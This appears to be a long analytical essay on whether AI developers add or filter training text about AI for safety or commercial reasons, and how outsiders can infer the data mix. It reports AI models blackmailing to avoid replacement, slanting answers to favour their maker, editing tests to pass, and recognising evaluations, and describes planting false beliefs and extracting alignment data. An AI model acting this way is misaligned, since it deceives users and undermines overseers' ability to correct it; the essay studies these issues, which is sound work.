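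Text about AI can help make a model safe, help sell it, do both or do neither. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the text helps | Example | Why someone could dispute this |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and sales | A tax assistant finds its own mistake and tells the customer | It may do little for safety, since the assistant had nothing to gain by hiding the mistake |
| Mainly safety | An AI could avoid shutdown by deleting a message, thinks it over and leaves the message alone | Customers also want software they can turn off |
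| Mainly sales | A columnist praises the developer's chatbot and agrees with the company about regulation | A model that trusts its developer may accept correction more readily |
| Neither | A museum guide explains how early chess computers worked | Accurate knowledge of AI helps a model give advice about it |

Removing text can also help sales. A developer that drops reports of chatbot errors, job losses or its own misconduct ends up with a model that produces less criticism of the developer.

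Whose conduct a text describes can help show why a developer removed it. Under the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model may copy what it reads about AI systems. A report that a firm replaced its call centre with a chatbot describes a decision by managers, so the hypothesis gives no reason to remove it. The same is true of a report of a lawsuit against the developer. Reports of AI errors are harder to classify. Repeatedly reading that chatbots invent citations might lead a model to invent more of them, but if it never read this, it couldn't warn a student to check.

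A developer could still defend removing stories about its own misconduct by arguing that a model that distrusts its maker might resist correction. That argument isn't absurd, but it would justify hiding any fact that embarrasses the company. A developer with this worry could instead add text about why people, even flawed ones, should be able to correct an AI.

People will disagree most about stories of ordinary kindness and reliability. Those who think these stories help safety can cite Anthropic's suggestion that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough, while sceptics can cite the poor results of the novels with AI companions. Anyone who bases a case on the mix of documents should therefore have two people sort the same documents separately and report how often the two disagree.

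### Amount, fiction and truth

The amount of added text matters because safety scores eventually stop improving. Tice and colleagues tested their small models throughout midtraining and found that most reached their final scores fairly early, so they suspect that much less data would have been enough. If a developer's scores level off after 1 billion tokens and it adds 5 billion, the other 4 billion need an explanation. The developer may have added them as a precaution, since a test can miss gains that matter in other situations. That explanation is plausible if the extra documents resemble the first billion tokens, but weak if they are mostly praise.

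The levelling-off point differs between developers, though. Kutasov and colleagues saw blackmail keep falling as they added documents about Claude's constitution, and they expect more documents to help further. An outsider who takes the small-model result as a general limit would wrongly accuse Anthropic of padding. Outsiders need the developer's own curve to judge this, and few will have it.

Inspectors can also check whether the data marks fiction as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues described the stories they generated about an AI living up to the constitution as "clearly fictional". The documents for the small models included news articles and research papers about events that never happened, which a model could mistake for real reports. This is a real risk, because researchers use the same technique to plant false beliefs. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation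 Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents containing false facts, including bad advice on baking cakes. A model that reads thousands of invented audits in which hospital software behaved impeccably may conclude that auditors have found hospital software trustworthy.

But a developer may have a good reason to leave the labels off. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the constitution better than chat did, and they think this is because models learn most of their true information from text in document form. A label might weaken this effect, but it evidently doesn't eliminate it, since Anthropic's openly fictional stories reduced misconduct. A missing label is therefore weak evidence of motive, unless the unlabelled text names a real product and makes claims that would help sell it.

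A related question is whether the data describes present AI truthfully. Kutasov and colleagues tried several framings for their documents about Claude. One said that Anthropic wants Claude to have a certain trait, which is true if Anthropic does want it. Another said, as an observed fact, that Claude tends to have the trait, which may be false when the document is written. The developer hopes that training on the claim will make it true, in which case it was only temporarily false.

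If documents that describe a model as having a good trait fail to instill it, the developer has a model that wrongly claims the trait. Kutasov and colleagues report a gap between what their models said Claude believes and what the models said they themselves believed, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. But models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, so the documents did more than teach Claude to recite it. A developer worried about the gap could state the trait as an aim and describe the current model's faults accurately. Such text would probably sell fewer subscriptions, so including it would be some evidence of sincerity.

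### When a developer filters anyway

Filtering looks more suspicious than adding text because it can remove criticism. The filter for the small models is a useful check on that suspicion because its developers were not selling a chatbot.

The filter worked by matching words. It removed any document containing a term from one group, which included science-fiction villains such as Skynet, AI safety organisations, nine AI laboratories and general terms such as "large language model". It also removed documents that paired a word like "robot" with a negative one like "manipulates" or "dangerous". The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and they accepted many false alarms to achieve this.

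Those false alarms included a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, held at Carnegie Mellon University, and an essay that called badly applied AI "a dangerous snake oil". The filter would remove a story in which a robot manipulates its owner but could keep one in which the robot delights its owner. Many AI companies would be happy to lose such negative portrayals, yet Tice and colleagues built the filter for an experiment, published its logic and said it was probably unsuitable for commercial training. So a filter that removes criticism of AI can come from people with no commercial interest in removing it.

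The same filter removed every document that mentioned OpenAI or Anthropic, including flattering ones, and its most common triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". This would be a bad choice for a company that cared only about sales, because customers often ask chatbots about AI, and a model with no training data on the subject would embarrass its maker. A developer that wanted a flattering portrayal would keep product documentation and admiring reviews and remove coverage of lawsuits. A narrow filter aimed at bad publicity therefore suggests a commercial motive, while a very broad filter is weak evidence against one.

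Tice and colleagues don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, partly because filtering adds little once the data includes good examples. When they added the good-AI documents during the last part of base-model training, the finished assistants made the bad choice 12 percent of the time if they had trained on filtered text and 9 percent if they had trained on unfiltered text. The difference may be chance, but it doesn't support filtering. The researchers also worry that a filtered model would give poor advice on AI risk and be less useful in safety research.

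A filtered model might also be worse at avoiding misconduct that it discovers by chance. If a model that has never read about reward hacking discovers during training that it can pass a programming test by editing the test, it has no way to recognise this as a known fault that its developers would want it to avoid. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think its answers were closer to random because it had a poor idea of how an AI should behave.

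A developer that filters anyway may have reasons unrelated to sales. If it decided to filter before this evidence existed, the evidence can't count against it. If it knew about the evidence, it may have doubted that results from small models apply to its own, or it may have removed only a narrow topic, such as how it monitors its models' reasoning. A team may also filter out of habit, because it already removes pornography and spam.

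A commercial motive would be more plausible if a developer knew its filtering had a drawback and did not try to limit it. A developer that cares about safety and removes text on AI risk should want to know whether its model can still explain AI risk. It could test this by asking the model to summarise the main arguments, and it could restore missing knowledge by adding a careful overview. If it does neither, the most likely explanation is still carelessness, but if the filter also keeps good news about AI, a commercial motive becomes a serious possibility.

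### Less flattering alternatives

A developer could try to get the safety benefit without making the model more favorable toward AI in general. One way is to tie good conduct to a special token, a symbol that appears nowhere else in the training text. The developer writes stories in which the character named by the symbol behaves well, and later tells the finished model that it is that character. The model can then train on text about murderous computers and bad chatbots without treating them as descriptions of itself, and its assessments of AI products need not change.

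Using special tokens is an elegant idea, but the results so far are weak. The stories about a character with a made-up label, which did so poorly in the small models, were a test of it. The web also now contains many examples of real AI assistants behaving well, and a model that identifies with a brand-new symbol may learn less from them. Because the method is still unproven, a developer's choice not to use it is almost no evidence of the developer's motives.

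Even less evidence supports tagging text by source. A developer could begin each synthetic document with a line saying that an AI wrote it for training, so that the model might learn the behavior the document portrays without treating it as a factual report. Tice and colleagues suggest a similar possibility for ordinary web text, adding context to discussions of AI misconduct instead of deleting them, but they don't report testing it.

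Kutasov and colleagues report two alternatives that work. One is the small set of ethical advice conversations. The other contains no portrayal of AI. The team took its existing safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model could call but never needed. The user's requests stayed the same. Misconduct on the honeypot tests fell noticeably faster during training than it did with the original exercises, though the improvement was small.

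A developer that adds flattering stories may still be using these methods too. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from the different methods add up, so a careful developer might use all of them. The choice is more informative about motive if the developer relies on the stories instead, particularly after its own tests have shown that the advice conversations work better. But a team that handles only pretraining data might never have had that choice, because the advice conversations belong to post-training.

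### How outsiders can see the mix

The best evidence is the data itself. Tice and colleagues released about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents along with their filtered training data, so anyone can read what they added. From a random sample of 400 documents, a reader can estimate the share of any one kind of text to within about 5 percentage points, not counting disagreements over how to classify the documents. Removed text is harder to study because it is no longer in the data to be sampled. An outsider needs the filter's rules or a copy of the data from before the filtering.

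Most commercial developers don't release their data, and their published summaries tend to describe where text came from. Anthropic's 2025 system card, for example, mentions data that the company generated. Knowing a document's source doesn't help an outsider much here, because the same generator could produce both the hospital scheduler and the clinic's beloved assistant. A summary that gave token counts for each of the four kinds of text would be far more useful, and the developer wouldn't have to publish any documents.

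When a developer releases neither its training data nor a good summary, outsiders have to infer the mix. They can look at the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers commonly build it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into one token, so a token's position in the finished list is a clue to how common it was. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the order of merges to estimate the shares of languages and code in that text. For Llama 3, Meta added tokens to an older OpenAI tokenizer, and the paper estimated that the text behind those additions was 48 percent non-English and 30 percent code.

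In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each token was in a tokenizer's hidden training text. They learned the relation between a token's position in the vocabulary and its frequency from texts they had, then applied it to the tokenizer. Their errors were as low as 3 percent of the true value, but averaged about 15 percent when they learned the relation from a single domain, such as mathematics or code.

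That's impressive, but the method reveals little about how the data portrays AI. It might show how often the word "robot" appears, but not whether the robots behave well. Zhang and colleagues also note that the text used to build a tokenizer may differ from the text used in pretraining. If a developer built its tokenizer before generating its stories, the tokenizer would contain no trace of them.

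A second approach works from what the model writes. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, prompt a model with neutral openings, let it write freely and use a classifier to sort the results into domains such as web pages, books and code. Classifiers make systematic mistakes, so the researchers first measure these on text of known origin. If π is the list of true shares and C records how often the classifier gives each label to each kind of text, then the average reading p should be

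p = Cᵀπ

and they look for the π that fits best. Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of web text and 20 percent of code as web, and it labels 69 percent of the model's writing as web. If w is the true share of web text, then 0.9w + 0.2(1−w) = 0.69, so w is 0.7. The raw reading was off by only a point here, but the correction matters more when a classifier often confuses two domains.

With six broad domains, the estimated mix overlapped with the true one by about 94 to 95 percent for three of the four models and 79 percent for the fourth. The overlap was 62 to 66 percent with 17 domains and 30 percent with 87 programming languages. Even the estimates with high overlap are too coarse to detect a 1 percent addition. For one model with a 94 percent overlap, the method estimated Wikipedia's share at 2.0 percent when it was 0.1, and that of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange at 0.1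 percent when it was 2.9.

Luo and colleagues also replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of a small model's training text with toxic material. Their method estimated 7.9, 12 and 22.7 percent, which is the right order but two to three points too high each time. With errors of that size, the method could not reliably detect a 1 percent share of stories about AI. Such stories are also much harder to pick out from ordinary writing about technology than toxic text is. When the researchers used the method to separate two overlapping collections of web text, its accuracy for one model fell from 95 to 42 percent. They also warn that post-training may distort the results, and every commercial chatbot has been through a lot of it.

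Outsiders can do more if the developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Minder and colleagues compared the internal activity of models before and after a narrow round of further training. They ran both versions on unrelated web text, and the average difference in activity over the first few tokens indicated the subject of the training data. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions.

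The traces mostly vanish when the developer mixes in ordinary text. With one ordinary document for every synthetic one, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The last-stretch recipe in the small-model experiments used that proportion, 500 million tokens of synthetic documents and 500 million of other text, for reasons unrelated to hiding the traces. So a developer could follow a respectable published recipe and leave few traces. The method also requires the model from just before the extra training, which developers may not release.

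Another method gets models to repeat their post-training examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave an open model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model produced questions and answers very close to ones in its training set, often with small changes that defeat a letter-by-letter comparison. An outsider might recover stories or sample conversations about noble AIs this way. But the researchers confirmed their matches by searching a training set that the model's developers had published. Without a published set, it's hard to tell whether a story comes from the training data or is new. Barbero and colleagues add that the attack doesn't immediately apply to closed models, because their users don't control the markers.

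For most commercial chatbots, outsiders can't currently detect a 1 percent mix or sort its contents. Unless the developer discloses the data, outsiders can only ask the developer about the features described in this section.

### Two mixes with the same safety score

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each add 5 billion tokens of text about AI to 500 billion tokens of web text, and both describe the addition as a safety measure. On the same held-out evaluation, each company's model misbehaves in 12 percent of scenarios when trained with the added text and 20 percent when trained without it. Both companies release their data and ablation results.

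| Feature | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 80 percent stories of temptation, 20 percent ordinary helpfulness | 30 percent stories of temptation, 30 percent ordinary helpfulness, 40 percent praise of Birch's products and its views on regulation |
| Filtering | Removes descriptions of how Alder monitors its models | Removes text that names Birch alongside "lawsuit", "layoffs" or "error" |
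| Amount | Scores stop improving after 4 billion tokens | Scores stop improving after the 1.5 billion tokens of temptation stories |
| Fiction | Labels stories, but not invented news articles | Labels nothing |
| Present AI | Says that Alder's model sometimes invents citations | Says that Birch's model never invents citations, which is false |

Birch looks bad on all five lines, but a single decision to add praise explains the subject, most of the excess amount and the false claim about citations, so these three aren't separate pieces of evidence. Birch's filter was a separate decision and is probably stronger evidence of a commercial motive, because it protects only Birch and a model can't learn misconduct from a report of layoffs. The missing labels add very little, because Alder didn't label its news articles either.

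Birch might say that it wrote the praise so that its model could answer customers' questions about its products. That isn't a safety reason, and it would justify only accurate product descriptions, not the false claim about citations or the views on regulation. The 1.5 billion tokens of temptation stories produced all the measurable effect, and Birch may have added them entirely for safety. It is better to judge each part separately, because a critic who treats the whole mix as one decision will either excuse the praise or condemn the stories.

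Alder's data shows less about its motives than its clean record suggests. A company that cared only about sales might have chosen the temptation stories too. The surplus billion tokens seem to be a precaution, since they are the same kind of text as the rest. The only part of the mix that probably loses Alder sales is the admission that its model invents citations, and Alder's lawyers could have asked for that.

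## What the model's answers can show

Outsiders can rarely read a commercial model's training data, but anyone with an account can question the model. They can ask about its conduct, meaning what it does when it could gain by behaving badly, such as by hiding a fault, or about its opinions, meaning what it claims about the world, including AI and the company that made it. Good conduct is necessary for safety and also helps sales, while flattering opinions help sales without making the model safer.

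A hospital assistant might record a wrong dose, notice, and report its own mistake. If a doctor then asks whether AI note-takers are reliable, it might answer that they get doses wrong fairly often, including its maker's product. A developer who cared only about safety would be content with this model, while a sales department would like the self-report but not the answer to the doctor.

A model's opinions are also a matter of conduct when honesty is at stake. A model that slants an answer to protect its developer misleads the person who asked, which is misconduct. So the developer can't count the model's flattery of the company as part of the safety gain, though the flattery may well be an accident.

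### A liking for AI that rival models share

Some opinions favour AI in general. Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models for advice, and the models usually ranked AI first. That may be good advice, since nobody knows how often a model should recommend a career in AI, so the researchers also asked for quantities they could check.

One test used US labour records for 2,004 jobs, half of them AI-related and half closely matched jobs that weren't. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11 percent and the others by 3.5 percent. In a subset of 495 matched pairs, the AI jobs actually paid 2.7 percent more, but an AI job title alone raised the models' estimates by 10 percent. Another test asked how many degrees and other credentials a programme had awarded in a given year. The models overestimated the totals for AI programmes by a further 28 percent compared with neighbouring computing programmes.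 This is better evidence of a bias towards AI in particular, because a general enthusiasm for technology would have inflated the estimates for both kinds of programme.

All 11 models, from rival companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and IBM, leaned towards AI in both tests. The result is therefore nearly useless for identifying a developer that curated its data for sales, because models from developers that didn't would show the same lean. The size of the salary bias varied from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points, but the paper doesn't establish why. Trabelsi and colleagues offer three explanations that they didn't test: the models learned from enthusiastic public writing, their instructions tell them they are AI assistants, and human raters reward ambitious answers.

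A second shared preference is for model-written prose. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that models choosing between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film tend to pick the one a model wrote. The same five models wrote those descriptions and did the choosing, so the data can also be used to test whether each model favours its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices and removed the effects of some writers being popular with everyone and some choosers liking model-written text more than others do. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which is compatible with no self-preference.

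The null result is informative because, by Żatuchin's calculation, the data would have revealed a premium of 5 points 97 percent of the time, though they could easily have missed one of 3 points. The shared preference is far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people.

This evidence is weaker because the models date from 2024 or earlier and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. More importantly for the question of motive, a model's preference for its own prose is different from a tendency to protect its developer, so GPT-4 could show no preference for its own sentences and still treat OpenAI leniently.

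### Do models protect their makers?

An own-company asymmetry is a difference between how a model treats its maker and how it treats comparable firms. Finke and Casper (2026) tested this most directly in *Corporate Loyalty*. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News, and gave them to 21 models, three from each company. Each story came with one of 25 requests, such as to summarise it, to say whether the author was fair, or to advise on cancelling a subscription. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for tone, substance and completeness. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers, so they couldn't choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results.

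They fitted a statistical model with a separate adjustment for each story, each tested model, each judge and each request. In simplified form, the measure of partiality is

partiality = (own model on own stories − own model on other stories) − (other models on own stories − other models on other stories)

Suppose a company's model averages 3.4 on stories about its maker and 2.9 on stories about everyone else, a gap of 0.5. If other companies' models average 3.1 and 2.8 on the same two sets, then 0.3 of the gap comes from the stories about the maker being milder, and the other 0.2 is partiality. Finke and Casper divide partiality by 4, the largest possible gap, so this company would score 0.05.

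In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for forecasts and advice in which the company's name should make little or no difference, and changed only the name. In one question, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In another, the user passes on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tags a company, and asks how likely it is that any company will reach human-level AI through language models by 2035. Each question had three wordings, and each wording had seven versions: one with no company named and one for each of six companies. Six models answered every version 1,000 times, which makes 21,000 answers per model per question.

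Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance of the bubble bursting 6.5 percentage points lower when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in another company. The gap was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no overall lean towards OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against its own maker, putting the chance 1.2 points higher when the investment was in Google. Results for the post about language models were similar. Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.2 points more optimistic when the post tagged Anthropic, while Gemini was 3.9 points less optimistic when the post tagged Google.

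| Maker | Partiality on negative news stories | Lean in the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Towards Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | None overall |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | Not tested |
| Meta | −0.003 | Not tested |
| Google | −0.011 | Slightly against Google |

Only the first four partiality figures are distinguishable from zero. Even xAI's is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, although Finke and Casper argue that this understates the effect, because no model that people would use could get near the maximum. The two papers' findings about OpenAI could both be true even though they seem to conflict, because a model can treat its maker's scandals leniently without biasing its forecasts about the economy.

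Betley and colleagues also tried a task closer to ordinary use. A user with an interesting job is offered a duller, better-paid one and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. The team varied the pair of companies in the question and collected 1,200 responses from each model. Another model then rated how strongly each summary favoured leaving. All the Claude models made the research sound more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Gemini again showed a slight bias in the opposite direction.

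The results for Claude Fable 5 show how hard this would be to notice. According to one well-known paper, employees can reshape a dull job into a meaningful one, which is a reason to take the offer. Claude cited the paper in 50 percent of answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Each answer cites a real paper and summarises it defensibly, so a single user would have nothing to object to. Claude did mention a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, which the other models almost never did.

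### What a fair comparison needs

A chatbot will probably describe a damaging story about its maker differently from one about a rival, but the difference may reflect how serious each story is rather than bias. A fair answer about a slow refund should sound milder than one about a chatbot praising Hitler. Among the candidate stories that Finke and Casper collected, the average score for reputational damage was 6.0 out of 10 for xAI, 2.9 for Anthropic and 1.5 for Alibaba.

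An outsider can pair controversies of similar severity, although somebody has to judge the severity. Finke and Casper avoided most of this problem by giving the same stories to every company's models. Betley and colleagues went further by changing only the name in the text. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the name can still be a legitimate reason for a different answer. Someone who mentions investing in Google might want to know how Google would survive a crash, and Gemini's reasoning sometimes included this interpretation. The question about the tagged post is better in this respect because it explicitly covers any company.

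Matching also has to account for what the model knows. Claude models voiced doubts that an article was genuine in 22 percent of their answers about Anthropic stories and 9 percent of those about others. Some of this doubt came from stories published after the models' training data ended, which the models could not recognise. When Finke and Casper adjusted for each model's knowledge cutoff, Anthropic's partiality fell only from 0.047 to 0.045.

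Testing models from other companies helps show whether a model favours its own developer out of loyalty or because of the developer's reputation. Betley and colleagues had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, picked the answers labelled Claude Opus 3 for 37 percent of mathematics questions and those labelled GPT-4o for 26 percent. An agent running a Qwen model, made by Alibaba, also favoured the answers with Anthropic's labels, so at least some of Claude's preference could be a belief about quality that other models share. That belief may not explain all of it, because Claude rated GPT-4o as the better model for everyday chat questions when asked directly, but still picked answers labelled Claude Opus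 3 more often on those questions.

The wording of a question can reverse a model's apparent bias. In the bubble forecast, GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI an advantage of 0.7 points with a casual wording and a disadvantage of 1.0 points with a plain one. Both differences were statistically significant, with 1,000 answers for each company named, so a study that used only one of these wordings could have reported solid-looking evidence that GPT-5.5 protects its maker, or that it does the opposite. Averaged over the three wordings, the difference nearly vanishes. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards Anthropic with every wording of both questions, which is much harder to dismiss as an effect of wording.

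A large sample reduces random error only in whatever the sample varies. Żatuchin's analysis of choices between texts gives a formula for the standard error of an own-model premium, the typical size of its random error:

standard error = √((s² + p(1−p)/n) / (k−1))

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of choices each model makes about each writer, p is the typical share of choices that go to the model-written text, and s is the variation between pairs of models that more choices don't remove. With his estimates of s = 0.037 and p = 0.7, five models making 200 choices each give an error of about 2.5 points. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 only reduces the error to 1.9 points. Ten models making 200 choices each reduce it to 1.6, with 20,000 choices in total instead of 75,000. By the same reasoning, someone investigating a single chatbot would probably learn more from adding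 stories, wordings and rival models than from asking the same question many more times.

It also matters which version of the product is tested. Betley and colleagues mostly used the models without the long instructions that companies attach to their consumer chatbots. In a separate test, they told Claude that a good or a bad cause would receive a donation depending on its estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Claude's estimates drifted towards the good cause, but adding the instructions from Anthropic's app cut the bias by more than half in two of the models. Nobody checked whether those instructions also reduce the lean towards Anthropic.

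### From the answers back to the data

Suppose a careful test finds that a model answers differently about its own developer than about other companies. To infer a commercial motive, we would have to work out from the answers what was in the training data, and then why the developer chose that data. Even the first inference is uncertain, because the difference in answers has several possible explanations.

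Ordinary web text may also explain why a model favors its maker. If web text is favorable to a company, models from every maker will tend to favor that company, and comparing them cancels out the effect. But web text could also lead a model to favor its maker more than rivals' models do. People generally speak carefully about their employers. A model that has learned this pattern, and whose instructions say who made it, might start speaking like an employee even if no one added text about the company to its training data. Finke and Casper raise a more worrying possibility, that a model comes to treat its maker's reputation as useful to its own goals.

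Post-training and related documents may also cause the asymmetry. Finke and Casper suggest that internal text from employees might get into the data, and employees may write about their company more warmly than outsiders do. Betley and colleagues point to Claude's constitution, which describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success but also says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps people. A model could absorb the first idea more thoroughly than the second, so the document might cause the asymmetry even if its writers were trying to prevent it.

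The donation test suggests how a model could favour its maker without any interest in sales. Models that have learned to care about good outcomes sometimes skew an estimate to bring one about, so a model that thinks its maker is good for the world might skew an estimate in its maker's favour. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that skewed their estimates most for the good cause, but it didn't favour Google.

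Legal caution could also make a model seem protective of its developer. A developer that fears defamation claims may train its model to avoid accusing any named company, and an outsider who asks only about the developer would mistake this for bias. Asking the same questions about rivals removes most of the confusion. Rivals could sue the developer over accusations, so legal caution should make the model at least as careful about them as about its developer.

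Chance could easily explain a difference between two conversations in a screenshot, but it is a poor explanation for the results of the large studies. In Finke and Casper's test, shuffling the scores a million times almost never produced a gap as large as those of the four partial companies.

These explanations limit how much an asymmetry should raise the odds of a sales motive. Finke and Casper tested seven companies and found an asymmetry at four. If none of the seven had curated their data for sales, asymmetries would occur at 4/7 of companies without a sales motive, and the likelihood ratio in favour of a sales motive could be no higher than 1 ÷ (4/7) = 1.75. If exactly those four had curated for sales, the ratio would be very large. The published results fit both assumptions, so we can't use them to estimate how often a company with no commercial motive ends up with a biased model, which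 is the number that matters most.

Anthropic's models allow a rough check on portrayal curation in particular. If the constitution documents and stories that the company has used since Claude Opus 4.5 made Claude more loyal, later models should be more partial than earlier ones. Finke and Casper estimate partiality at 0.057 for Claude Sonnet 4, which came before the change, and at 0.047 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.037 for Claude Opus 4.7, which came after. The error margins overlap heavily and Anthropic changed much else, so these estimates don't show that the texts reduced partiality, but they also don't support the suspicion that the texts increased it.

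The newest models were the least partial at all four companies that showed the effect, but this decline may be less reassuring than it seems. Finke and Casper note that newer models may be better at recognising a test, and they found at least 23 answers in which Claude models remarked that someone might be testing them.

Finding no bias toward the developer in a model's answers doesn't rule out a commercial motive either. Betley and colleagues point out that the model may still prefer its maker but keep that preference out of its answers. The developer could also have curated for favourable opinions of AI in general, which would help its rivals almost as much as itself. Tests that compare companies can't detect this, and tests for a general liking for AI can't show which company is responsible.

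### Testing the text directly

All four papers examined models that companies had already released, and those differ in many ways. To find out how benevolent-AI text affects a model's opinions, a researcher needs models whose training data differs only in that text. The models that Tice and colleagues released come close, so the remaining step is to test the opinions about AI that each version expresses.

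The questions should have recorded answers that predate the models' training data. For example, one might ask whether a medical AI in a named trial missed more or less than 10 percent of tumours, or whether more or fewer than 50 lawyers had filed briefs with invented citations by a certain date. Each needs a matching question on a subject other than AI, such as how many tumours radiologists missed, to detect a version whose answers have become more optimistic about everything. The true answer should be favourable to AI for half of the questions, because otherwise a model that always gave the unfavourable answer would look well informed.

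The score for each version is the share of its answers that are wrong in AI's favour minus the share that are wrong in the other direction. The tilt towards AI is this score minus the same score for the partner questions. These models are small and have limited knowledge, so the questions should offer two options, and the researcher should present them in both orders. The order of the options alone moved some of the results in Żatuchin's data by as much as 42 points.

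If about half the answers are flattering, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions with 80 percent power takes about 1,570 questions. Subtracting the results on the partner questions doubles that to about 3,100 of each kind. This is manageable, since the existing test of conduct takes a similar amount of work.

The number of trained models is a bigger obstacle. With only one model of each kind, asking more questions doesn't remove chance differences between training runs. Since the good-AI documents also work late in training, a study could use less compute by repeating only the last 1 percent of base-model training, several times for each kind of text, starting from the same partly trained model. One kind should be text that only praises AI, like the story of the clinic's new assistant.

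| Conduct | Estimates about AI | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | No tilt | The text does what safety needs, and flattering answers in a commercial model probably have another cause |
| Improves | Tilt in AI's favour | A developer who cared only about safety could get a flattering model too |
| No change | Tilt in AI's favour | The text helps sales and not safety, at least in small models |
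| No change | No tilt | The text does little, or the test is too weak |

The second outcome would be the most awkward for critics. A model's rosy view of AI would be almost no evidence of its maker's motive, because sincere safety work produces the same view. The outcome would also be awkward for developers, who would know that their safety measure makes the model less accurate and would have to decide whether to correct the inaccuracy, perhaps by adding truthful reports of AI failures.

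The third outcome seems most likely for the text that only praises AI and contains no hard choices. A developer who added such text after seeing that result would need a reason other than safety.

Training on the documents about hard choices could also make a model rate AI as riskier than the ordinary model does, because those documents dwell on what an AI could do wrong. The model would behave better, but its answers would be worse advertising, so a developer that kept using the documents anyway would give outsiders some real evidence that it cared about safety.

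These results may not hold for large commercial models. Most of the effect on conduct disappeared in OpenAI's larger model, and the effect on opinions might also disappear, or it might grow. A developer that has already trained two versions of its model to test how the documents affect safety could ask both versions the questions about AI with little extra work.

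## What the developer's conduct and records can show

Developers also leave evidence of their motives in what they do before and after changing the training data. A developer that wants a safer model has to test whether the added text makes it safer, while one that only wants the model to think highly of AI can skip most of that testing, because chatting with the model is enough to check. Outsiders can see some of this conduct in research posts, incident reports and stock market filings, even when the data stays secret.

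### What a safety motive predicts

If safety was a sufficient motive, the developer would probably have gone through the steps in this table, in roughly this order.

| Step | Why a developer that wanted safety would take it | Would a developer that wanted only sales take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe a failure | It needs a problem to solve | Yes, if customers had heard about the failure |
| Diagnose the cause | A fix for the wrong cause may not work | Perhaps, but any plausible cause would do |
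| Run ablations | It needs to know which text does the work | Probably not |
| Use a held-out evaluation | A familiar test can hide misconduct | Probably not, since a familiar test gives better scores to advertise |
| Disclose the limits | Other people may rely on the method | Only limits that don't put customers off |
| Stop when the benefit ends | Extra text costs money and may make the model less capable | Not if the text still makes the model sound good |

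A sincere developer might add documents about well-behaved AI as a precaution, before any model has failed, so the lack of an earlier failure is weak evidence of a commercial motive. A missing ablation, which would compare models trained with and without the documents, is more worrying if the developer could easily have run one.

### Anthropic's blackmail case, step by step

Anthropic's work on blackmail is the best-documented case to check against the table, and it began with the failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84 percent of test runs, even when its replacement would have similar values. Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*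 adds that Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail or accept its replacement, and that the company saw no "major new risk" in its findings.

Some evidence of the failure comes from outside Anthropic. Apollo Research, a group that Anthropic hired, tested an early version of Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. This finding makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the problem, although it wasn't about the blackmail scenario.

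The dates of the diagnosis fit a safety motive too. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first released model that Anthropic trained on the new documents and stories, and Kutasov and colleagues published their explanation in May 2026. But only Anthropic knows whether the team reached its diagnosis before it wrote the documents, so an outsider can't rule out that the company liked the stories first and found the reason for them later.

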